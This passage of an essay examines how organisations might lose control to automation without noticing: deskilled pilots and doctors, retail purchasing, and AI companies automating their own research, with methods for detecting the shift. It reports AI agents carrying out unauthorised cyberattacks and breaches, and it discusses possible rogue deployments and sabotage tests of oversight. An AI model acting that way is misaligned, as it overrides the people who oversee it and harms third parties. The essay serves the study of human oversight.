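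A firm can pass this point without automating anything new. Suppose that on the day the retailer automates purchasing, it could return to human buyers in three months. Each year after that adds another three months, as former buyers leave and the rest get out of practice. If the retailer loses $2 million in sales during each month of the changeover, going back costs $6 million at first and $6 million more each year. A retailer that can afford $30 million reaches its limit after four years, without anyone making an unusual decision. If a bad third year cuts what it can afford to $18 million, it is already past the limit.

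Moon and Boudreaux mention theories in which people eventually lack the skills, institutions and political standing to reclaim decisions. In a company, a lack of standing might mean that directors no longer take a colleague seriously when she proposes going back to human buyers.

### An ability that nobody uses

Managers can learn something about who controls purchasing from ordinary business, for example by rechecking a sample of orders, but it gives them very little evidence about whether the buyers could manage without the software. When a buyer corrects two of the day's 90 proposed orders, she shows that she can improve a proposal, but not that she could write all 90 orders without any proposals to work from.

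A hospital has the same problem with its backup generator, and solves it by starting the generator regularly. With monthly tests, a fault goes unnoticed for about two weeks on average, but without them it stays hidden until the power fails. Similarly, a retailer that never practises working without its software will not find out whether it still can until the software fails, and the more reliable the software, the longer that takes. Managers may therefore not notice that the company has lost this ability, even if they know exactly how many decisions they have handed over.

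An outage tests whether staff can work without the software, without anyone having to arrange it, but it is usually too short to be a good test. Buyers might get through a day by repeating last week's orders, but that would not work for a whole winter.

### What a firm needs besides skill

People lose skills they do not practise, and the best evidence on this comes from cockpits and hospitals. A firm can also lose the people who have the skills. A buyer who leaves takes knowledge that nobody wrote down, such as which supplier always delivers late in August. The firm's records may not replace that knowledge. Someone who studied five years of the software's orders could learn that the retailer buys extra kettles every October, but not whether the reason is cold weather, a supplier's discount or an old error.

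The retailer could recover in a few months by hiring buyers from rivals that still employ them. If the whole industry has stopped training buyers, there is nobody to hire, and recovery might take many years.

Even a firm with skilled buyers may be unable to use them in place of the software, because other systems have come to depend on it. The economist Brian Arthur gave the classic account of this kind of *lock-in* in 1989. He showed that when competing technologies each become more attractive as more people adopt them, small early events can decide which one wins, even if another would have served everyone better in the long run.

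His reasoning applies to retailers if suppliers adapt to whatever their customers use. Suppose human buyers are worth $100,000 a year more to a retailer than software, other things being equal, but each method is worth $5,000 a year more for every other retailer that uses it. Once software is used by over 20 more retailers than human buyers are, it is the better choice for the next retailer. If 60 other retailers all use software, a retailer that returns to human buyers alone gains $100,000 a year from the buyers but loses $300,000 a year because suppliers no longer cater for them. If all the retailers went back together and suppliers adapted again, each retailer would be $100,000 a year better off.

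The same thing can happen inside one company. The warehouse schedules its staff from the purchasing software's plans, and the finance department borrows against its forecasts. Each connection takes little work to add, and the person who adds it has no reason to consider what it would cost to remove the software later. Retraining the buyers would not undo any of these connections. Companies do replace systems this deeply embedded, but a struggling company may not be able to afford to.

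### Pilots who seldom fly by hand

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses industrial plants where an automatic system runs a process and an operator takes over if it fails. The operator needs manual skill to steady the process and cognitive skill to work out what is wrong. In studies the paper cites, experienced operators moved a process smoothly to a new output level with as few actions as possible, while inexperienced operators made the output swing above and below the target.

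According to Bainbridge, physical skills deteriorate without use, so an operator who has only watched for years may perform like a beginner. The operator will also have to take over when something has already gone wrong, and the less often the system fails, the less practice she gets at doing so. Similarly, an out-of-practice buyer at a retailer could make stock swing by ordering double when the shelves are empty and then nothing when the warehouse is full.

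Airline pilots provide a good test of Bainbridge's argument. Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). Werfelman's *Use It or Lose It* (2015) reports that the pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft well, even if they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with cognitive tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also lists recognising failures among the skills that eroded quickly in this study.

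This is discouraging for the retailer, because nearly everything a buyer does is cognitive. It also suggests that a drill can give false reassurance. An examiner who checked only whether these pilots could hold a course by hand would probably have passed them and missed the decline in their cognitive skills. But sixteen pilots is a small sample, and the finding that handling skills survive is in doubt, because Haslbeck and Hoermann reported in 2016 that heavy use of automation had diminished pilots' manual skills as well.

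The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), a safety alert sent to airlines that January, encouraged them to promote flying by hand when appropriate. According to AVweb's *FAA Urges Maintenance Of Manual Flight Skills*, flight data had shown "an increase in manual handling errors", and the FAA suggested that pilots practise when their workload was low. That September the Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013), which had analysed safety and operational data for the agency, delivered 29 findings and 18 recommendations. It identified lack of practice as one cause of the decline in manual skills.

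Progress after that was uneven. The FAA estimated that automation was in use for 90% of flight time, but government auditors found that the agency was poorly placed to determine how often pilots flew by hand. Only five of the 19 simulator training plans they reviewed specifically mentioned monitoring the aircraft and its systems. In Europe, according to the aviation safety agency EASA, some airlines required full automation except during take-off and landing, while others encouraged pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain altitude. *Maintaining Manual Skills* (Werfelman, 2017) describes another FAA alert, issued in May 2017, that urged airlines to let pilots fly manually. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) then set out recommended procedures and training in more detail.

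The aviation industry therefore noticed a slow loss of skill and changed its guidance, which is evidence against the idea that such losses always go unseen. But these documents are mostly recommendations rather than requirements, and the fact that the FAA had to repeat its advice suggests that not all airlines followed it the first time. Better guidance also does not show that pilots have recovered their skills. And aviation had unusual advantages that a retailer's buyers, for example, lack. Airliners still carry pilots, who take regular simulator checks, and investigators study their errors.

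### Endoscopists on days without AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious areas on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced such a tool at the end of 2021 and used it only on some days. It compares 795 examinations from the three months before with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 19 doctors had been in practice for almost 28 years on average.

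Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, and then after the clinics removed it. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so only the changes within each row of the table are comparable.

| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, later |
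|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

In the Polish figures, detection was lower after the tool arrived than before, both with AI and without it, although the drop with AI was small enough to be chance. A hospital manager who started measuring only after the tool arrived would miss this and conclude that AI had raised detection from 22.4% to 25.3%. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI in this way.

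There are good reasons to doubt that AI caused the whole Polish decline. In January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The extra work might have made doctors look less carefully, regardless of AI. The mix of patients also changed, though adjusting for age and sex made little difference. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls, which could partly be a return to normal after a lucky quarter. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed. Budzyń and colleagues call their own study hypothesis-generating, and *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) classes it as a signal that needs confirmation.

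Doctors with decades of experience are also unlikely to have forgotten within three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues think reliance on AI may have made the doctors less motivated and focused when they worked without it. If so, they had lost a habit of attention, which they could probably regain much faster than lost knowledge.

The Norwegian trial fits this interpretation. Experienced doctors did about as well after the clinics removed AI as before they introduced it. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, and suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once AI is removed completely. But AI made no clear difference to the experienced Norwegian doctors while they had it, so perhaps they never relied on it much. Among the inexperienced doctors, the apparent improvement in the final phase almost disappeared once the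 analysis allowed for differences between individual doctors, some of whom did fewer than 20 examinations in that phase.

A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues was more encouraging. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) reports that doctors' detection rates without AI did not decline over three years, and that those who were already good at finding adenomas improved. The study covered a single centre, and its research team included developers of the AI system. Doctors may also improve over three years for reasons unrelated to the AI.

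Together, these studies only weakly support the claim that people quickly lose skills when they work with AI. But they tested a mild form of automation, in which the doctors still moved the camera and looked at every image, whereas purchasing software takes over the whole task. The studies also provide little evidence about people who learn a job with AI from their first day, who may never acquire the skill that an older colleague could recover.

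In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that letting doctors practise some tasks less and concentrate on others is not inherently harmful, but becomes unsafe when hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need if the AI is missing or wrong. They recommend scheduling periods of work with the AI switched off, and keeping separate records of doctors' performance with and without it. A retailer could do the same with its buyers for one week each season, though their orders would be somewhat worse in those weeks.

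### Companies that brought people back

The payments company Klarna is often cited as a firm that changed its mind about automation. In February 2024 it announced that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million customer service chats in its first month, about two thirds of the total. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said it was hiring people for customer service again.

The change was smaller than it sounded, because Klarna added people alongside the software but took back little of the work. It started with two freelance agents who could choose their hours, which Siemiatkowski called an "Uber type of setup", according to Fortune (2025). Customer Experience Dive reports that the chatbot still handled two thirds of inquiries, and that one aim of the new setup was to replace thousands of outsourced workers. Siemiatkowski denied that this was a major change and expected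 Klarna's staff to shrink from 3,000 to 2,500 by the end of the year, according to heise online's *After AI offensive*. Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support* says that by early 2026 Klarna credited the assistant with the work of more than 850 full-time agents, and planned to use people for its most valued customers.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed a decision more clearly. In July 2025 it announced that 45 customer service jobs were redundant because an AI "voice bot" had reduced the number of calls. Staff said that calls were increasing, the bank was offering overtime, and team leaders had to answer the phones, according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*. The union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank told Information Age that it had been wrong to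 declare the jobs unnecessary. It apologised and let the staff choose between staying and voluntary redundancy, according to *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025).

The bank reversed a staffing decision within weeks, while the people concerned were still available. That is different from resuming work that nobody has done for five years. The union's victory also did not require the bank to switch off the voice bot.

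In both aviation and the Commonwealth Bank case, someone could count the failures, some people still had the skills, and an outside body pressed for action. Klarna fits this pattern less well. Its published figures showed that response times had improved by 82% since the assistant's launch and that repeat issues had fallen by 25%. It did have plenty of human agents, and some users were dissatisfied. The technology writer Gergely Orosz called the bot "underwhelming" and described it as a filter that customers had to get past to reach a person.

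These cases are probably not typical, because a successful reversal makes news and a firm that has lost the ability to reverse may never try. We therefore cannot infer from them how often firms lose that ability. They do suggest that a failure helps a firm take back control only if it comes while people can still respond. The banks' and airlines' failures also appeared quickly, as ringing phones or handling errors, whereas the savings from employing fewer buyers can mask poor purchasing.

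The more reliable the software, the more likely its first serious failure is to come when the retailer no longer has anyone who can take over. Suppose the retailer can return to purchasing by hand only in the first four years. If the software has a 10% chance each year of failing badly enough for everyone to notice, there is a 34% chance of such a failure in that time. If the yearly chance is 2%, this falls to 8%. The retailer may still reasonably prefer the more reliable software because it will fail less often. Purchasing by hand for one week each year would warn the retailer if its staff were losing the ability to take over, without waiting for the software to fail.

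## AI companies that hand work to their own systems

AI companies are probably the best current test of whether people can lose control to software without noticing. They automate their own work faster than most firms and publish figures on how much of it is automated. Many of their staff worry about losing control of AI, so they should be more likely than a retailer's buyers to notice if it happens.

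The best-known figures are for code. Anthropic says its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its shared codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The Next Web used that figure in *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, but The Decoder put it at over 90% in its headline about the same announcement. In October 2024, Google said AI wrote more than 25% of its new code. It later reported 50% and then 75%, and says its engineers review this code.

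Suppose a team of engineers writes 1,000 lines of code a week. If software takes over 800 of those lines, it writes 80% of the team's code. It also writes 80% if the engineers keep writing 1,000 lines and software adds 4,000, but the team then has five times as much code to check. If people can carefully read 1,500 lines a week, they can read all of the original 1,000 lines but only 30% of the new total.

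The Next Web reports that human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, so the company seems to have too much code to check. This is mildly reassuring, since code would not pile up if people had stopped checking it. But it also gives managers a good reason to automate review. If the queue later disappeared, no one could tell from the share of code written by AI whether people had found a way to keep up or had started to approve code unread.

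Writing code is also different from choosing what to build. A company's leaders can control its products without writing code, just as an architect can control the design of a house without laying bricks. The comparison is imperfect because programmers make many small choices that nobody specified, such as what an app does when a payment fails. Leaders do not control such a choice if they would have wanted something different but never hear about it.

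### Approving less and interrupting more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looks at how people supervise Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs code. New users let it act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions. Among people who had used it about 750 times, this rose to more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns instead of 5%. (A turn is the work the agent does between two messages from the user.)

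Experienced users approve fewer of the agent's steps individually but interrupt it more often, so neither measure alone shows how closely they supervise it. People who approve every step probably have little need to interrupt because they can refuse a bad one. With experience, they tend to let the agent work without approving each step and intervene when something goes wrong.

These figures are some evidence against the idea that people stop paying attention once they are used to software. However, an interruption shows only that a user noticed one problem, not how many she missed. People who distrusted the agent may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session, so those who stayed could have been more trusting from the start. The users generally set the tasks themselves, so the study provides little evidence about who chooses which tasks are worth doing.

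### Who chooses the research

Anthropic estimates the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The estimate rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, the figure Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Anthropic used its own models to rate Claude's role, so the estimates may exaggerate it.

The February figure suggests that the models did not often mistake work led by people for work led by Claude. People led nearly all the work that month, so frequent mistakes of this kind would have pushed the figure well above 1%. If the same models rated both months in the same way, such mistakes can't explain much of the rise. But work could have become more likely to be rated as led by Claude if Anthropic changed the models that made the ratings, or if staff began to describe their work differently.

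Even an accurate figure would not show who had control, because Claude can lead a project that people chose. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made a similar distinction in September 2026, when it announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI said that people still set its research priorities. It hopes to have a more capable AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

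Anthropic has also tested how well its models choose a direction within a project. It compared the next step a person chose in a research session with the step a model would have chosen. Its best model made the better choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to gentic.news. How much this means depends on how Anthropic judged which step was better. People were still better at choosing which problems matter and at recognising dead ends.

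At 51%, a researcher who always followed the model's suggestions would do about as well as one who always ignored them. At 64%, she would do clearly better, so she would have a good reason to follow them. A project might contain fifty such steps, and its results help determine which projects the company funds next. People could therefore keep the right to set priorities while more and more of their options resulted from the model's earlier suggestions. This is a form of agenda control, similar to drawing up a shortlist, but it can happen without anyone writing a list.

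Scientists in general do not seem to have handed AI much of the choice of what to study. IT之家's *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥*, a Chinese news report, summarises Anthropic's analysis of 207,000 research sessions from August and September 2026. Data analysis accounted for 48.1% of Claude Code sessions, compared with 27.6% of researchers' working time, while coming up with ideas and hypotheses accounted for 2.1% of sessions and 7.1% of working time. But one conversation about ideas can determine what a scientist does for a year, so the 2.1% may greatly understate the influence of these conversations. The figures also cover many fields, and researchers inside AI companies may behave differently.

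To find out whether its priorities had begun to follow an AI system's suggestions, a company would have to know what its researchers wanted before they saw the suggestions. Suppose a laboratory can fund ten projects a year. Its researchers write down their ten favourites, read the system's ten recommendations, and then make the final choice from both lists.

| | Year 1 | Year 3, if researchers give way | Year 3, if the two lists have converged |
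|---|---|---|---|
| Projects on both lists | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Remaining places that go to the researchers' favourites | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 1 of 1 |
| Funded projects that the system recommended | 5 | 9 | 9 |

If the researchers defer to the system, this is easy to see in the records, because the researchers lose five of the six disputed places. If the two lists converge instead, the researchers win the only dispute and seem firmly in charge, even though the system recommended nine of the ten projects.

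The lists could converge because the system learned what the researchers like or because the researchers came to like what it recommends. The laboratory could check against the lists from the first year. If the researchers now favour what the system recommended then, their preferences have probably changed to match its recommendations, whereas the reverse would suggest that the system adapted to them. Even if the researchers changed their minds, they might have had good reasons, such as a surprising experimental result. The published percentages for code and for work that Claude leads don't allow this comparison.

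### A doubling that nobody could date

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold meant to show when AI is changing its own development too quickly. The threshold is reached when AI helps the company make two years of progress in one. As Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the pace matters for control because each new model helps to build the next one sooner, which leaves less time to verify that each one is safe. A full check that takes six weeks would fill about a third of the time between models if they arrived every four months, and more than two thirds if they arrived every two.

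Anthropic's statements about this threshold changed quickly in late 2026. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report, and *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) follows the documents the company filed before going public. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

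| Date in 2026 | Statement |
|---|---|
| August | Anthropic: AI has made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| 26 October | Anthropic: it may not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | Anthropic: this has happened before, and it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR: Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before |
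| 9 November | Anthropic: it does not consider that its newest released model has met the threshold, though this is uncertain |
| 10 November | Anthropic: it has met the threshold, judging by its overall progress and what it expects from future models |

Zinner points out that the last two statements can both be true, because one is about a single model and the other about the company's research as a whole.

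The private version of the August report was less confident than the public one. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the numbers in that version. METR concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

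The threshold is a precise number, but nobody could say when Anthropic reached it. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if METR includes models from other companies. Some of this uncertainty is noise, and some comes from having to decide what counts as the normal pace of progress.

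Anthropic's statement of 2 November is some of the strongest evidence that insiders can miss a gradual change. The company employs people to measure acceleration, yet it told investors that it had previously failed to identify an acceleration until after it happened. This is stronger evidence than a warning about what may happen, because companies list almost every conceivable danger in documents like this but can get into legal trouble for false statements about what did happen. Zinner suggests that the delay occurs because researchers have already done the work by the time a benchmark trend shows faster progress.

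However, Anthropic missed a change in speed, and an organisation can miss such a change while still being in control. In the same filing, Anthropic warns that as it uses Claude to speed up its work, it may lose sight of some processes, which could become "difficult for any individual or group of humans to understand and control". This is almost exactly the hypothesis of unnoticed transfer, but Anthropic presents it as a risk and does not claim to have observed it.

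The company plans to respond by recording critical development work and using AI to search for threats, including concerning behaviour by AI systems. It would then have much better records than a retailer with automated purchasing. But people would mostly look at what the monitoring software flagged, so they would need some other way to check what it did not flag.

### What staff and outsiders could see

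Anthropic's staff notice that AI has changed their work. The Indian Express reports that, in informal polls and interviews, those who used the company's most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months before, they had reported half as large a gain with an earlier model. But such impressions are a poor measure. METR (2026) had already concluded in May that an earlier Anthropic survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions.

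The staff's estimate also seems hard to reconcile with a company progressing only twice as fast. One possible explanation is Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that says the gain from speeding up part of a process is limited by the rest. If AI makes 55% of the work 12 times faster and doesn't affect the rest, the whole job takes about half as long. People then spend roughly 90% of their time on the part that AI has not sped up, such as reviewing code or deciding which experiments to run, so they could easily feel that people still do most of the work.

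Anthropic told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and that fully autonomous contributions matter less so far. This supports OpenAI's similar remark about who sets priorities, though both companies were describing themselves. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR also found signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

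Outsiders disagreed about whether AI development was accelerating. Before METR published its findings, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell. METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, according to thezvi, who was surprised that the result surprised so many people. People who used only public models had less evidence, because some of it came from models that Anthropic had not released. METR's report may have served partly as a warning to the whole field, because it gave everyone the same public estimate.

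The public still cannot check that estimate properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement more than METR considers ideal. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the removals make METR's work harder to check. In a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. Those are reasonable grounds for secrecy, but they mean that competition, which pushes companies to automate, also makes it harder for outsiders to supply the reference point that insiders may lack.

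### How long companies took to find out

AI companies have sometimes been slow to learn what their agents were doing, even when the agents took plainly unauthorised actions. Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, was attacked on 11–13 July 2026 and disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not find until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR's *Featured Research* lists an independent investigation of the incident, dated 26 August.

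Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during tests that went back to April, at least three months earlier. The company might have learned of the breaches well before the announcement, but these dates do not show when.

These failures were sudden, more like Knight Capital's runaway trading than a slow change in who sets priorities. They also had victims with a reason to investigate. If OpenAI's research priorities gradually came to follow its models' suggestions, no outside organisation would find an intruder on its computers and complain. The delays make it more believable that a company could overlook a gradual change like this, but they are not examples of one.

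A related worry is that groups of agents could keep running inside a company without anyone knowing. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents at AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment" of this kind. Showing that any of them did so would take different evidence.

### Staff and executives who want to slow down

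Many people inside AI companies have objected to what is happening, which suggests that they can see it. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported his call, according to The Indian Express, while Nvidia's chief executive and President Trump disagreed. OpenAI also paused some of its training in August and again in September.

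An open letter creates some of the common knowledge that the students in the smoky room lacked, because everyone who signs can see how many colleagues have signed. After July, it would be hard to argue that AI companies were automating research without anyone inside them noticing.

The letter and the speeches show that people think progress is rapid and dangerous. Someone can believe this whether she still has complete control over her own company's research or has lost it without knowing. To notice the loss, she would need to see something more specific, such as a line of research continuing after the company's leaders wanted to drop it.

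On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from improving the models' capabilities to work such as safety and monitoring, and that more than 100 other employees were in the process of moving. Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay.

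If this account is accurate, Anthropic passes the counterfactual test for a very important decision, because its leaders wanted to delay the start of the next model and it was delayed. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see when pretraining starts. But it also notes that Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk, and accepts that the company probably did move something.

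The delay is small compared with the acceleration. If Anthropic is progressing at twice its old pace and stopped completely for six weeks, it would still make about 1.8 years' worth of progress at the old pace in a year. Its smaller research projects in fact continued during the delay. Leaders who can postpone one training run may find it much harder to slow the whole company for a year while their rivals carry on. Amodei argues that only a law can make every company comply, much as the retailers in the earlier example would keep their human buyers only under a binding agreement.

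Lifland (2026) goes much further in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, arguing for a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible while trying to negotiate an international slowdown. He and Amodei both see that the technology is moving quickly, so better information about its speed might not resolve their disagreement.

Anthropic has also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that would make future models more capable. Work on safety and security is exempt, and Tech Trenches complains that the company itself decides what counts. The rule could still be useful as a drill. If research slowed sharply during those two weeks, Anthropic would learn how much it depended on its newest model. But its staff could presumably keep using the previous one, so they would not learn whether they could still do the research without AI.

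## How soon measurement could reveal a slow shift

METR needed 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data to estimate how much the company's research had sped up. A retailer that wanted to know whether its managers were losing control of purchasing could start with a simpler measure, such as how often they override the automated system's decisions.

Suppose managers reject or change 10% of the software's orders, and this share falls by 0.1 percentage points a month. Every month an auditor reads 500 randomly chosen orders and counts the overrides, ignoring trivial changes such as a corrected address. Because she reads only a sample, chance can push her result up or down. The typical size of this error, called the *standard error*, is

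√(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.013,

or about 1.3 points. That is 13 times the monthly fall, so nobody could see the fall by comparing one month with the next. The measured rate would go up in about 48% of months.

The auditor does much better if she fits a straight line to the whole record. After about 27 months, the line's downward slope will typically be three times its standard error. If the true rate were steady, chance would produce a slope that steep in only about one record in 740. If she required only two standard errors, she would typically have an answer after about 21 months, but about one steady record in 44 would look like a decline. A firm that tracked 1,000 kinds of decision this way would get about 23 false alarms, compared with one or two under the stricter standard.

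Time helps the auditor in two ways, because she has more readings to average and the total fall gets larger. If σ is the standard error of one reading, the standard error of the slope after *n* months is about σ√12 ÷ *n*^(3/2). This shrinks to a third of the monthly fall, *b*, when

*n* ≈ 4.8 × (σ ÷ *b*)^(2/3).

The table shows how long this takes, with the total fall in the override rate by then in brackets.

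| Monthly fall | 500 audits a month | 5,000 audits a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 points | 11 months (4.3 points) | 5 months (2.0 points) |
| 0.1 points | 27 months (2.7 points) | 12 months (1.2 points) |
| 0.025 points | 68 months (1.7 points) | 31 months (0.8 points) |

A slower decline takes longer to find, but less has changed by the time the auditor finds it. This suggests that being slow is not enough for a shift to escape notice, provided the firm keeps counting the same thing in the same way until the decline is found, which takes more than five years in the slowest case.

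Extra audits are also less useful if the true rate varies for other reasons, such as busy Decembers. If it varies by about a point from month to month, 5,000 audits reveal the fall of 0.1 points after 23 months instead of 12.

Whether 27 months is soon enough depends on how quickly the firm loses the ability to go back. The retailer that could afford to return to human buyers only in the first four years would have 21 months left to act.

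### Compared with last year

A monthly report might instead use a rolling baseline, comparing the latest override rate with the average of the previous twelve months. Those twelve readings are 6.5 months old on average, so the latest rate is about 0.65 points lower. The gap is the same after five years, when managers override only 4% of orders, so waiting doesn't make the decline clearer. The gap has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so in roughly a third of months the latest rate would look higher than the previous year's average. The retailer would need about 21,000 audits a month for the gap to reach three standard errors. If the rate stopped falling at 4%, the gap would disappear within a year.

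The retailer could fix this by keeping the figures from its first year. It could then compare the average for the latest twelve months with the average for the first twelve, without needing any other statistics. The gap would grow by 0.1 points a month and reach three standard errors after about 28 months, almost as soon as the fitted line would.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) defines a formal index of lost control for a person who takes advice from an AI system. The index is what she could have achieved alone at the start, which serves as a fixed baseline, minus what she can expect to achieve later, with both judged by her original aims. If she could have achieved 100 alone and now expects 70, the index is 30. If good advice raises what she expects to 120, the index is −20.

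Changes in her aims, which the paper leaves for future work, are a problem for any fixed baseline. A retailer might decide in its third year, for good reasons, to stop reviewing small orders. Measured against its first year, it would then seem to be losing control. It could start a second record from that date but should also keep the first, because restarting the record after every sensible decision would amount to using a rolling baseline.

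### Planted errors and weeks without the software

Even a clear fall in how often managers override the software would not show whether they had become careless or the software had improved, since either would cause it.

The retailer can measure directly what share of bad orders its managers catch by planting errors. It slips some deliberately bad orders into the queue, counts how many the managers stop, and cancels the rest before they reach a supplier. If it plants 30 in a week, managers who catch 80% of bad orders will stop about 24, and managers who catch 20% will stop about six. The retailer could therefore learn within a week whether its managers catch most bad orders or only a few, which override rates would not show even over years.

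Planted errors can also reveal a slow decline with fewer checks than ordinary audits. If managers caught 80% of bad orders at the start, and the whole fall in the override rate came from careless checking, 20 planted errors a month would reveal the decline after about two years, roughly as soon as 500 ordinary audits a month. Most of the audited orders are good, so they don't show whether a manager would stop a bad one.

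The result depends on how obvious the retailer's planted errors are. A manager might catch an order for 40,000 kettles but miss one for 600. Managers who know about the test may also check more carefully, which is good for the firm but makes the result overstate how well they normally check.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version of this test for AI companies. A company would instruct an AI system to sabotage experiments or manipulate results in a copy of the system's normal working environment, and record the percentage of attempts that the company's oversight caught. The paper rates the feasibility of this as low to moderate, because the copy has to resemble the real environment closely. It also mentions related research in which one team hides an objective in a language model and another team tries to find it. These exercises show that people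 can run this kind of test, but they don't measure how well a buyer checks orders when she is tired and has already checked dozens.

The retailer could also withdraw either the software or the reviewers. Having buyers work without the software for a week would show whether they still can, much as the colonoscopy studies measured how well doctors did without AI after they had used it. Letting a random sample of small orders through without review would show how much the reviewers contribute. If 10% of unreviewed orders turn out to be bad and 8% of reviewed ones do, the reviewers are removing only a fifth of the bad orders. If the figures are 2.5% and 0.5%, they are removing four fifths. Managers override 2% of orders in both cases, so the override rate alone would not reveal the difference.

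Chan and colleagues suggest a similar comparison between AI systems working alone, people working alone, and the two together. If people mostly review the AI's work, and the two together do better than the AI alone, human oversight is still improving the results. An easier method is to compare the share of finished work that has defects at different levels of review. This comparison can mislead, because a sensible company reviews its riskiest work most closely. Closely reviewed code might then have more defects than code nobody read, even if the reviewers were excellent.

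### Asking people to explain their work

Someone can pass all these tests without understanding the system she is responsible for. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes an oral examination. Independent auditors pick a piece of research, and the people responsible for it explain how it works and why they built it that way. They may use AI to find and display their work, but not to answer the questions. For every important aspect, at least one of them has to give an adequate answer. Otherwise, the company must pause any release that depends on the work.

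Randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), cited by Bodkin and colleagues, give the proposal some support. Developers in the experiments learned a new programming library. Using AI impaired their understanding of the concepts and their ability to read and debug code, and it did not make them significantly faster on average.

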